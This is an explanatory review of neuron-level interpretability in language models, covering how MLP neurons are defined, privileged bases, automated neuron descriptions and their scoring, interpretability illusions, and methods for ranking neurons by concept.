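# Studying individual neurons in language models: discovering concepts, comparing architectures, and practical uses

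## What a neuron is and why it is studied on its own

Neuron-level analysis is a branch of interpretability, which tries to explain how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. It examines a language model's units singly or in small groups to find out what text activates them and how they then affect the output. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021), a survey that supplied much of the field's vocabulary, traces the practice to 2015, when Karpathy and colleagues plotted single units of small recurrent networks. They found some units that tracked a word's position in its sentence and others that stayed active inside quotation marks. Researchers still disagree about whether single units are the right thing to study, and some of the confusion arises because they use the word "neuron" to mean different things.

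### Inside an MLP block

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then uses the final vectors to compute a probability for every possible next token. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions, and the MLP block (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network) then processes each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector already there instead of replacing it, so every position carries a running sum from the first layer to the last, called the residual stream.

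Neurons, in the sense most common today, sit in the middle of the MLP block. Let x be the vector that enters the block at one position. Neuron number i has a list of input weights wᵢ, as long as x, and an output vector vᵢ of the same length. The block computes

hᵢ = f(wᵢ · x)

output = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₙvₙ

The product wᵢ · x is large when x points in the direction of wᵢ. The function f acts on each of these numbers separately. Its simplest version, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Many models also add constants, which don't affect this explanation. The result hᵢ is the neuron's activation at that token. Since vᵢ stays fixed once training ends, a neuron can only add more or less of the same vector to the residual stream. *NEAT* (2025), a method for tying neurons to concepts, calls the two halves the subkey and the subvalue, and defines a neuron as a subvalue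 weighted by a coefficient that comes from its subkey. The architecture doesn't force the halves to match, so the text that activates a neuron can be quite different from the words the neuron makes more likely.

Newer models such as Meta's Llama series use a gated form, in which each neuron has two lists of input weights, gᵢ and uᵢ:

hᵢ = f(gᵢ · x) × (uᵢ · x)

The first factor works as a gate. It is close to zero when gᵢ · x is well below zero, and it grows when gᵢ · x is positive. The second factor can have either sign, so a gated neuron can have a large negative activation, which pushes the residual stream in the direction opposite to vᵢ. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, count a neuron as having fired when its activation is positive. This rule suits the ungated form but would miss a gated neuron's negative activations. Arora, Wu and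 colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, label the two signs, or poles, separately. Their L23/N8079− is the negative pole of neuron 8,079 in layer 23 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and its automatically written description concerns the word "is" in statements about state capitals.

A language model can have hundreds of thousands of neurons. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons each, for a total of 307,200. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 each, for a total of 458,752. Llama has about five times as many parameters but only about 1.5 times as many neurons, partly because each neuron has more weights. A neuron in GPT-2 XL has 3,200 weights (two lists of 1,600), while one in Llama has 12,288 (three lists of 4,096).

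### Two meanings of the word

Sajjad and colleagues use "neuron" much more broadly, for any single dimension of the output of any component. In their example, BERT base, a 2018 model from Google, a layer's output has 768 neurons and the output of one attention head has 64. Feldhus and Kopf use the word only for the hidden units of the MLP block. The two usages can refer to entirely separate sets of units, such as the 12 × 768 = 9,216 neurons in BERT base's layer outputs and the 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 in its MLP blocks. The broad usage continues in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, where de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) call the residual stream's coordinates neurons.

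A result about one kind of unit need not hold for the other, and the reason is a piece of algebra. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) begins with a network that has no nonlinear function in it, f(x) = xW₁W₂. Anyone can rotate its hidden vector xW₁ by a matrix O, and undo the rotation in the next step:

f(x) = xW₁OO⁻¹W₂

The network still gives the same output as before for every input, but each coordinate of the rotated hidden vector is now a mix of the old coordinates. There is therefore no more reason to expect the old coordinates to have individual meanings than to expect the new ones to.

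If a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate in the middle, rotating the coordinates and then rotating them back can change the result. Suppose two hidden units receive the values (1, −1). ReLU turns them into (1, 0). If the values are first rotated by 45 degrees, they become (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The nonlinearity ties the computation to one particular set of coordinates. A set that the architecture singles out in this way is called a privileged basis. According to the *Primer*, this makes single neurons more likely to be independently meaningful, though it doesn't guarantee that they are.

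The hidden units of an MLP block have a privileged basis. So do the units of LSTMs, the recurrent networks behind much of the older literature in the survey, because they too pass through functions that act on each coordinate separately. The residual stream has no privileged basis by design. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training algorithms, explains this for transformers that use RMSNorm, a step that rescales each vector to a standard length. If the stream is rotated and every matrix that writes to it or takes input from it is adjusted to match, the model's function stays exactly the same. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that the learned gains that usually follow the rescaling do act on single coordinates, though they can often be multiplied into the next matrix. Attention-head outputs also lack a privileged basis. The survey's definition of a neuron therefore includes units whether or not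 the architecture singles them out.

Arora and colleagues looked for small sets of units that account for Llama 3.1 8B's choice between singular and plural verbs. The sets were about 100 times smaller when they chose from the MLP's hidden activations than when they chose from the coordinates of the MLP's output, which the block adds to the residual stream. Only one matrix multiplication separates the two. The researchers hypothesize that the privileged basis explains the gap, but do not claim to have proved it.

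In trained models, the coordinates of the residual stream are not arbitrary, although the algebra suggests they should be. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, followed up earlier evidence of this privileged basis and tentatively attributed it to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales updates coordinate by coordinate. According to Anthropic's page on the study, they had confidently ruled out two other possible causes, layer normalization and rounding errors. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, then tested the Adam explanation on a model of 12 million parameters. When they replaced Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent, the privileged basis did not appear.

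The effect seems to be real but slight. de Varda and colleagues recorded the residual streams of language models on 627 sentences. They used some of the sentences to pair each coordinate of one model with the best-correlated coordinate of another, and measured the correlation on the rest. They then repeated this with one model's coordinates randomly rotated. Across 12 pairs of models, the average correlation was 0.27 with the native coordinates and 0.25 with rotated ones. The correlation was higher with the native coordinates in every pair, but a rotation chosen to maximize the match gave a much higher correlation than either, so de Varda and colleagues call the coordinates "partially canonical". In a separate comparison, the advantage of native coordinates was close to zero in untrained models and grew during training, which is consistent with the explanation based on Adam.

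*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) can be reconciled with this result. It compares nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small research model, trained from different random starting points, and concludes that their residual streams differ, to a first approximation, by a random rotation. That approximation could easily miss an advantage of 0.02. The paper also measures how far the fitted rotation is from no rotation at all, but this distance would be about the same if the copies had the same coordinates in a different order, which the pairing method of de Varda and colleagues allows for. On present evidence, a single residual coordinate carries a little more information than a random direction would. That is a weak reason to expect a single coordinate to represent a concept, and almost no evidence about MLP neurons, which de Varda and colleagues did not test.

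### From "is it there?" to "which units hold it?"

Most work on the insides of language models has studied whole layers. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes a typical case, in which Bürger and colleagues collected the activations of layer 12 of Llama-3-8B on true and false statements and trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on them. After some preprocessing, the probe told true from false in 94% of test cases. So the layer contains information about truth in a form that is easy to extract. The score doesn't show whether five coordinates hold that information or four thousand. An ordinary linear classifier could reach the same score after any rotation of the layer, so its accuracy can't be used to learn about individual coordinates, even in principle.

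Sajjad and colleagues distinguish what knowledge a representation contains from how that knowledge is structured within it. Questions about structure include whether some neurons specialize, and whether a piece of knowledge is stored in one place, spread across many neurons, or stored several times over. Neuroscientists have argued over similar questions for decades. Some point to cells that respond to one particular person, others to recordings from monkeys in which many cells respond to several aspects of a task at once.

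To make the questions testable, the survey loosely defines a concept as a group of words that share a linguistic property, such as ending in "-ed", being a gerund, or naming a city. A focused neuron learns a single concept by itself, while group neurons represent a concept only in combination.

The raw material is a large table with a row for each word of a text collection and a column for each neuron, filled with activations. The survey defines three tasks on it:

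- Given a concept, rank all the neurons by how closely they are tied to it.
- Given a neuron, find the concepts it represents.
- Given a set of neurons, find subsets that encode similar knowledge.

Ranking and naming fail in different ways. Ranking neurons by their relevance to a concept always puts some neuron first, even when none has much to do with the concept, while naming a neuron's concepts can only find those present in the text collection. Grouping was the least developed of the three tasks in 2021. According to the survey, most methods ignored interactions between neurons because trying every combination is computationally infeasible. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) avoids this search by estimating each neuron's contribution to the output over millions of prompts, linking neurons that repeatedly contribute together,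 and splitting the resulting network into densely linked communities. These communities differ slightly from the groups in the survey's third task, since neurons that work together need not encode the same thing. They also leave many prompts unexplained.

In their survey, Sajjad and colleagues argue that neuron analysis had already discovered concepts inside models, allowed comparisons between architectures by where the relevant neurons lie, and opened the way to practical uses. The uses they list include correcting bias by changing the neurons behind a prediction, shrinking a model by removing less useful neurons, picking a few informative neurons as inputs for a more efficient classifier, and guiding the design of new architectures. A correlation is enough to report that a neuron goes with city names, but changing a model's behaviour through that neuron requires showing that the output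 depends on it. Sajjad and colleagues concede that most studies of their time had not tested this. They also call most of the applied work preliminary, and point out that methods cannot be checked against a reference list of the neurons that truly carry a concept, because no such list exists.

Arora and colleagues add that neurons are convenient to study because they are already part of the model. Sparse autoencoders, the main alternative, are separate networks that rewrite activations as combinations of learned features. They need extra training and reproduce the original activations only approximately.

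The main obstacle to studying neurons individually is that many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated concepts. Such a neuron's activation alone does not reveal which concept is present, and no single short description fits the neuron. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) regard polysemantic neurons as widespread and a fundamental challenge to the whole approach. Feldhus and Kopf agree, and attribute the problem to superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading them over overlapping sets of neurons. De Varda and colleagues are less discouraged, because a neuron that codes for several concepts may still carry more information about one of them than a random mixture of all the neurons would.

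## Describing a neuron from the text that activates it

The most direct way to find out what a neuron represents is to run a large amount of text through the model, record where the neuron is active, and look for what those places have in common. Karpathy and colleagues found their quotation-mark units this way, by colouring each character of a text by one unit's activation and inspecting the result by eye. This method works without a ready-made list of concepts, but a person has to look at every neuron. Ten seconds is rarely enough for one neuron, and even at that pace the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL would take more than 850 hours.

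### Top-activating examples and their limits

Kádár and colleagues (2017) ranked short stretches of text by how strongly each one activated a unit, and read only the top of the list. These top-activating examples are still the usual starting point, but they don't show which part of an example matters. If a neuron's top examples are all sentences about court cases, it could be responding to legal vocabulary, to a formal style, or to the single word "plaintiff". Na and colleagues (2019) tried to identify the relevant part automatically. They broke the top sentences into words and phrases, built a test input from each candidate by repeating it, and kept the candidates that activated the unit most. A repeated phrase isn't normal English, so a strong response to it may not carry over to ordinary sentences.

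Another approach starts from known concepts and combines them. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) reviews work by Mu and Andreas (2020), who correlated neurons' activations with concepts to build compositional explanations. Such an explanation could be "verbs, but not in questions". Mu and Andreas observed all the neurons and picked out the meaningful ones by their responses, instead of choosing a few by hand.

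All of these methods are limited to concepts that occur in the text collection. *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (Poerner and colleagues, 2018) generates new text instead of searching for it. In one case, a corpus search suggested that a neuron responded to horse racing, but the generated text showed that it responded to racing in general. A search can't reliably distinguish the two if most of the racing in the collection involves horses.

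Generating such text is harder than generating an image. An image can change by tiny amounts, so an algorithm can compute which small change would raise a neuron's activation, make it, and repeat (this is gradient ascent). There is no small step from the word "horse" to the word "car". Poerner and colleagues got around this with the Gumbel softmax trick, which gives each position in the text a blend of all the words in the vocabulary:

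pₜ = softmax((θₜ + gₜ) / τ)

θₜ holds one adjustable number per word, gₜ is random noise, and softmax turns the results into proportions pₜ that add up to one. The model receives the average of the word vectors, weighted by pₜ. Because θₜ can change gradually, gradient ascent works on it. The temperature τ controls how evenly the weight is spread across words. At low values, nearly all the weight falls on one word, which can then be printed as text.

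In a small model that combined vision and language, the generated text activated the target neurons more strongly than any text found by a simple search of a large in-domain corpus. Stronger activation does not necessarily make the text better at explaining the neuron. Sajjad and colleagues warn that the method often generates nonsensical sentences that are difficult to analyse on their own. The blog post *What does BERT dream of?* reports that similar experiments on BERT, a larger model, "did not work out as well as we hoped".

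Using the model's weights can sometimes reduce the dependence on example text. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) does this for the first layer of GPT-2 small. An attention head scores the tokens around it, exponentiates the scores, and divides each by their sum, so the weight on one token normally depends on all the others. Gibson studied heads that spread their attention widely and whose scores depend only weakly on content. He argues that for these heads the sum stays nearly constant as long as the general mix of tokens does. He therefore estimated it once, from a single "calibration text", and treated the heads' combined output as a weighted total over the surrounding words. This approximation let him find hundreds of first-layer neurons that respond to context, without ranking a large corpus for each. The simplification applies to first-layer heads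 of this kind, and the inputs to a neuron in layer 30 are much harder to trace back to words.

### Explain, simulate, score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave both the reading and the checking to GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's strongest model. They applied the same procedure to every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL:

1. They ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each from GPT-2 XL's training data through the model, and picked the five excerpts that contained a neuron's highest activations.
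2. GPT-4 received these excerpts along with the activation at each token, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. In a separate run, GPT-4 received only the description and some text, and guessed the neuron's activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10.
4. The score of the description was the correlation between the guessed activations and the real ones.

A made-up example shows how the score behaves. Suppose a neuron responds to the four tokens of "from Paris to Rome" with activations of (0, 8, 0, 6), and GPT-4 has described it as "mentions of Paris". A simulator working from that description would guess something like (0, 10, 0, 0). With aᵢ for the real activations, sᵢ for the simulated ones, and ā and s̄ for their averages, the correlation is

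r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²)

The averages are 3.5 and 2.5, so r = 45 / √(51 × 75) ≈ 0.73. The description misses Rome but still gets a score that would place it among the better ones in the study. If the description were "European capitals", the simulator might guess (0, 10, 0, 10), and the correlation would rise to 0.98. The description "place names" would lead to the same guesses and the same score, even if the neuron didn't respond to rivers, villages or mountains, so this text wouldn't reveal that the description was too broad.

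Most real scores were much lower. In its post of the same title, OpenAI acknowledged that "the vast majority of our explanations score poorly". According to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the study's activation data, the average score was 0.15, and scores fell from early to later layers. OpenAI counted more than 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) puts the number at about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. The often-quoted figure of 1.7% refers to the roughly 5,200 neurons that scored above 0.7, not to these 1,700.

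Human contractors wrote better descriptions than GPT-4, but theirs also scored low, so GPT-4's weakness as a describer explains only part of its low scores. OpenAI lists other possible reasons. Some neurons may be highly polysemantic, and others may respond to a single thing that people have no word for. A short phrase would fail to describe either kind, whoever wrote it. GPT-4 also tended to name a broad category when the neuron responded to a narrower one.

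OpenAI raised the scores by having GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples, test them on the neuron, and revise the description. Using a more capable model to write the descriptions also helped. Scores also rose when the model being described was trained with a different activation function, the f in the formula for a neuron, which suggests that how easy a neuron is to describe depends partly on the model's architecture.

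OpenAI says most of the neurons whose explanations scored well were not interesting. Many neurons respond to a particular word wherever it occurs, so a lookup table from tokens to activations predicts them well. The researchers found some of the more surprising neurons by looking for cases where a description did better than such a table, which happens when context matters. Some of these neurons responded to similes. The team also reported a neuron that reacts when a repeated pattern breaks.

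The procedure also describes only a neuron's strongest activations, because Bills and colleagues found that including weaker ones lowered the scores. Using more than five excerpts didn't noticeably improve them. Weaker activations do matter, at least in image models, where a neuron's influence on the output comes fairly evenly from all inputs, not mainly from those that activate it most. Along with the top examples, OpenAI released text samples from several activation levels for each neuron, so other researchers could examine weaker activations too.

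### Later describers

Most later systems keep the basic idea but change the model that writes the descriptions, the text it is shown, or the way descriptions are scored. Choi and colleagues (2024) at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, described the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B using text from web pages and a million chatbot conversations, so that the examples would include the kind of text on which people use the model. They generated several candidate descriptions for each neuron, scored them by simulation on text that the describer had not seen, and trained a new describer on the highest-scoring ones. The new describer has only 8 billion parameters, but its descriptions score higher than those of GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. This greatly reduces the cost of describing hundreds of thousands of neurons. However, because the describer is trained to write descriptions that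 score well, its descriptions are likely to contain any faults that the simulation score misses.

Feldhus and Kopf list two more systems from 2025 that describe neurons. Gur-Arieh and colleagues added information about a neuron's effect on the output, and applied their system to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 small. Kopf and colleagues built PRISM, which can give one neuron several descriptions, and tested it on GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B. A single description of a polysemantic neuron must omit some of its concepts or cover them with a vague phrase. How often this matters is disputed, since according to a 2026 audit of Qwen3-32B, most neurons have one main function.

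Scoring methods changed along with the systems, so it is hard to say how much descriptions have improved since 2023. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared a neuron's average activation on text that fits the description with its average on text that doesn't. PRISM's evaluation also used the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen text that fits the description activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen text that doesn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Neither measure can be compared with the 2023 average of 0.15, and even simulation scores are not comparable when the described model, the text and the simulator all differ.

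Feldhus and Kopf have a more basic objection to simulation. It relies on a second language model that is also poorly understood, so a high score may reflect the simulator's skill at guessing patterns as much as the quality of the description. Paulo and colleagues (2024) simplified the simulator's task to a yes-or-no judgment of whether a text would activate the unit.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, criticized simulation scoring in its work on the features of sparse autoencoders, but the criticism applies equally to neurons. A description can leave out things that activate the neuron, which lowers its recall, or include things that don't, which lowers its precision. Simulation scoring is biased toward recall because it tests a description mainly on text that activates the neuron strongly, and randomly chosen text rarely contains the near misses that would reveal an overly broad description.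 One remedy is to have a language model write new text that fits the description and count how much of it activates the neuron. This tests precision directly, but only on the examples the model writes. If the description is just "stop", EleutherAI notes, the model might write only sentences with "don't" before the word and none with "won't".

Sparse autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights can produce features whose descriptions score about as well as those from a fully trained model, presumably because some of the regularity in the text survives the random weights. This result is for autoencoder features, not neurons, but it is a reason to run the same check on neurons before treating a good score as evidence of a learned concept.

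Human judges would remove the need for a simulator, but they are expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) studies the cost for image models, using inputs from the whole range of a neuron's activity. With 180 inputs per neuron and three raters per input, checking one description costs about $2.20, and the estimated correlation has an expected error of 20 to 25%. At that price, checking one description for every neuron in GPT-2 XL would cost about $676,000.

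The 2023 procedure is still in use. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of language models, offers it with newer models writing the descriptions, and sometimes shows several descriptions of the same neuron. For neuron 0 in the first layer of GPT-2 small, GPT-4-turbo wrote "words that indicate personal names or locations". GPT-5, using the same method, described mentions of a particular NBA player, runs of repeated numerals, and patterns resembling ASCII art. The two descriptions overlap only on personal names, and the site gives no score for either. Such descriptions are best treated as hypotheses about the neuron, and two lines of work show how they go wrong.

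### When the dataset changes

Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) looked for concepts in single units of BERT by collecting the sentences that activated each unit most. Within one dataset, these sentences often seemed to share a clear theme. In another dataset, the same unit's top sentences also shared a theme, but an unrelated one. The researchers called this an interpretability illusion. According to *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, they concluded that none of the themes reflected what the units encode.

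They found two causes, the geometry of BERT's embedding space (the vectors that represent text inside the model) and the narrow slice of possible English sentences that a typical dataset covers. If a unit responds to a complicated mixture of properties, its top examples in each dataset will come from whatever part of the mixture that dataset contains. The "horse racing" neuron is a mild case, because racing and horse racing are at least related.

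The illusion also appeared for linear combinations of units, so studying other directions in the same space instead of single coordinates doesn't remove it. Its geometric cause may be specific to BERT's vectors and may not affect MLP neurons as much, but narrow datasets are a problem for any unit. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every hypothesis on several datasets, which takes little effort and would catch the most obvious cases. Transluce described neurons using both conversations and web pages, which covers more kinds of text, but pooling the two sources into one ranking doesn't test whether a description based on one holds for the other.

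### When the description has to predict

Huang and colleagues treated each of the 2023 descriptions they tested as a claim that the neuron activates on all strings that fit the description and on no others. They randomly picked 300 neurons from those that had scored at least 0.8. To test whether each neuron activates on all fitting strings, they had GPT-3.5 produce 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put them into sentences. To test whether it activates on no others, they searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those strings fit the description. More than 95% of the resulting sentences were valid in a manual check, and the researchers left out the faulty and ambiguous ones.

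The descriptions had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50, meaning that 36% of the strings that should have activated a neuron did not, and half of the strings that did activate it were outside its description. One neuron, described as responding to "days of the week", was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Another, for "reflexive pronouns", responded to "themselves" but not to "herself". The average F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.56. When Huang and colleagues paired descriptions with random neurons, F1 was zero, so the descriptions contained information about their neurons. Recall may be low partly because any activation above zero counted, whereas GPT-4 had based its descriptions on the strongest activations.

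A description can score above 0.8 despite errors this large because the scoring used only ten excerpts, five from the top of the ranking and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is described as "years 2000 and 2001", so half of the description is wrong. The mistake shows up only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, and in the other 99.5% of cases the description can get a perfect score. Among the 300 neurons, the original score did not predict F1 (the correlation was −0.1), but all of them had scores above 0.8, and a strong relationship would be hard to see in such a narrow range.

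Some errors come from the wording of the descriptions. More than 30% contain the phrase "related to", and many have the form "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves unclear whether a question mark counts. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might work better. That would remove the ambiguity, but only specialists could follow the descriptions.

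They also tested whether the model uses the neurons as the descriptions imply. OpenAI had already pointed out that a neuron that activates on periods might prompt a capital letter next or help to count sentences, and its description would be the same in both cases. The test swaps activations between two inputs. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model answers 2024. The researchers then run the same prompt again, but give the chosen neurons the values they had for "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the answer should change to 2001.

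Huang and colleagues ran tests of this kind on concepts that cover 27% of all the descriptions, including numbers, verbs and locations. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, changing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital. They chose neurons in three ways: at random, by GPT-4's descriptions and scores, and by a simple correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the concept in the text. On most tasks, the neurons chosen by description changed the answers about as often as random ones. They did better than random ones only for numbers, and even then they did much worse than the neurons chosen by correlation.

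This result counts against the descriptions more than against the neurons, because plain activation data located neurons that affect the answer where GPT-4's descriptions could not. In the first layer, where correlation worked best, the top 20% of neurons (1,280 of 6,400) accounted for 80% of the effect. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing one neuron was enough to change the answer as predicted. They tried only a handful of tasks on one model from 2019, and a neuron may have its effect in a task that nobody tested. Still, the selection method that worked best in their experiment started with a concept and looked for neurons that correlate with it, rather than starting with a neuron and looking for its concept.

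## Finding the neurons that carry a given concept

To rank neurons for a concept, a researcher collects text, labels the tokens or sentences where the concept is present, runs the text through the model, and checks which neurons' activations match the labels. This method can't discover unexpected concepts, because someone has to think of each concept and label it first. But it scores every neuron against the same labels, and nobody has to describe what each neuron does.

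### Scoring neurons one at a time

Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens. A neuron fires on 40 of them, the concept holds on 50, and both are true on 30. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, measured this kind of match by intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (tokens where the neuron fires and the concept holds) / (tokens where at least one of these is true)

The neuron fires or the concept is present on 40 + 50 − 30 = 60 tokens, so the IoU is 30/60 = 0.5. IoU excludes the other 940 tokens. If they counted, a neuron that never fires would score highly because it would agree with the labels on 950 of the 1,000 tokens, even though its IoU is zero.

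Precision and recall show the kind of mismatch between the neuron and the concept. The concept holds on 30 of the 40 tokens where the neuron fires, so the precision is 0.75. The neuron fires on 30 of the 50 tokens where the concept holds, so the recall is 0.6. Together they give an F1 of 0.67. For a single neuron, F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two measures rank neurons in the same order.

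These numbers depend on what counts as firing. In their language experiments, Mu and Andreas counted any activation above zero, which suits the ReLU neurons they studied. Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, avoided choosing a threshold by using average precision. They ranked sentences by a neuron's highest activation in each, from highest to lowest. At each sentence that contains the concept, precision is the share of sentences up to and including that one that contain it. Average precision is the mean of these values. If the first, second and fourth of four sentences contain the concept, the precisions are 1, 1 and 0.75, and the average is 0.92.

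Each of their 1,641 concepts is a word in one particular dictionary sense, such as "note" meaning a reminder. For 1,344 of the concepts, the contrasting sentences did not contain the word. On this test, RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model similar to BERT, had a median of seven units per concept, out of 221,184, with an average precision of at least 0.95. For the other 297 concepts, the contrasting sentences used the same word in a different sense, and good matches were much rarer. In each of the ten models, at most 17 of these 297 concepts had a unit that reached 0.985. A neuron that responds to "note" in every sense would score perfectly on the first test, so some of the seven units may detect only the word and not its sense. The score measures how well a neuron separates the labelled text from the contrasting text the researcher chose.

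Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, proposed a simpler score that uses only averages:

rⱼ = Σ |qⱼ(z) − qⱼ(z′)|

Here qⱼ(z) is neuron j's average activation on words with the value z, such as past tense, and the sum runs over all pairs of values. If a neuron averages 1.2 on past-tense verbs and 0.2 on present-tense verbs, its score is 1.0. The method needs no threshold or training, and it also works for neurons that respond by becoming more negative. However, it ignores how much a neuron's activation varies, so a noisy neuron with averages of 10 and 8 scores higher than a reliable one with averages of 1.2 and 0.2. Sajjad and colleagues recommend rescaling all neurons to the same mean and spread before probing, because the spread differs greatly between layers. Rescaling would also remove this problem.

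### Combining concepts into a formula

Some neurons respond to a combination of concepts, so no single label fits them well. Mu and Andreas therefore also used IoU in the other direction, keeping the neuron fixed and searching for the logical formula that matches it best. They used a beam search, which started with single concepts, kept the ten best, extended each with another concept using AND, OR or NOT, kept the ten best results, and repeated this up to a maximum length. This method is fast but can miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, a 2025 follow-up, aims to guarantee finding the best one. It separates the examples that carry a single concept label from those that carry several, and works out how each operator affects the two groups.

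The language model Mu and Andreas studied was a small recurrent network for natural language inference. It takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). They examined the 1,024 neurons of its last hidden layer on 10,000 sentence pairs. The available concepts were parts of speech and the 2,000 most common words, each in either sentence, and several levels of word overlap between the sentences.

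For neuron 39, the search found a formula that requires "nobody" in the hypothesis and no "hair", adverbs or "'s" ending in the premise, with an IoU of 0.465. The "nobody" condition makes sense, but the exclusion of "hair" may be an accident of the 10,000 pairs. Allowing longer formulas can't lower the best possible score on the text used for the search, so their higher scores are only weak evidence that they are right.

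The formula helped predict a mistake. Neuron 39 has a negative weight towards "implies" and a positive one towards "contradicts", so adding "nobody" to a hypothesis should push the model towards "contradicts" whatever the sentence means. Given the premise "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen", the model correctly labelled the hypothesis "The ladies are cooking" as implied. Mu and Andreas then changed the hypothesis to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking". The correct label became "neutral", but the model predicted "contradicts". They caused the same error through neuron 133, which responds to couch-related words, by adding "near a couch" to a sentence about women sitting around a table.

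These are a few handmade examples, and adding "nobody" to a sentence may affect many neurons besides number 39. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) objects that Mu and Andreas did not check whether their explanations reflect the model's behaviour. The examples show that the formulas can point to a weakness in the model, but they do not show that a particular neuron causes it.

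Mu and Andreas also found that the better a short formula matched a neuron, the less accurate the language model was on inputs that activated the neuron (a correlation of −0.60). In an image classifier, the correlation was positive (0.31). The language model's correlation was probably negative because its task was to judge whether one sentence implies another, which rarely depends on a few words. A neuron that a list of words describes well is probably tracking a shortcut, so a neuron can match a concept well without helping the model.

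### Training a probe on many neurons

Scoring neurons separately can miss neurons that are useful only in combination. Suppose neuron A responds to both past tense and French, and neuron B responds only to French. Subtracting B from A isolates past tense. A probe trained on both neurons can learn this subtraction. It would then give B a large weight, so a large weight doesn't always mean that a neuron responds to the concept.

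Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, trained linear probes and ranked neurons by the absolute size of their weights. Written for a single concept, the probe minimizes

loss = −Σᵢ log P(lᵢ | xᵢ) + λ₁ Σⱼ |θⱼ| + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

The first term is small when the probe gives a high probability to the correct label lᵢ of each word xᵢ. The other two terms penalize large values of θⱼ, the weight on neuron j, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strengths of these penalties.

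The L1 penalty, based on absolute values, pushes the weights of unhelpful neurons to exactly zero. The L2 penalty, based on squares, spreads weight over neurons that carry the same information. For example, suppose two neurons always have identical activations and need a total weight of 2. Putting all of it on one neuron gives a penalty of 2 under L1 and 4 under L2, while splitting it equally gives 2 under both. Using L1 alone may therefore drop one of the neurons, because the penalty is the same either way, while L2 keeps both because splitting the weight lowers the penalty. Dalvi and colleagues combined the two penalties, a method known as the elastic net, to find focused neurons without losing groups of similar ones.

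L1 regularization suits a search for a single neuron. In 2017, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever used it on a recurrent network trained on product reviews and found one unit that tracks whether a review is positive or negative. This "sentiment neuron" is probably the best-known neuron in a language model. But sentiment influences the wording of reviews far more than that of most other text, so we can infer little from this case about how a general-purpose model represents less central concepts.

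Dalvi and colleagues studied recurrent networks that translate or predict text. To count the neurons for a concept, they went down the concept's ranking of neurons until the weights added up to 25% of the total. In the translation models, a couple of neurons were enough for the months of the year, and fewer than ten for the full stop at the end of a sentence. Nouns, verbs and adjectives each took several dozen, and place names were also spread across many neurons. Months are a closed class, which has a fixed set of members, while nouns are an open class, which keeps gaining new ones. The ten words that most activated one month neuron were the names of nine months and "presidential".

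A simpler explanation for this result is that the noun neurons may each cover a different group of nouns instead of jointly representing the concept of a noun. There are many thousands of nouns to cover, but only twelve months. The neuron count doesn't distinguish the two explanations, and it also depends on the 25% cutoff and the penalties.

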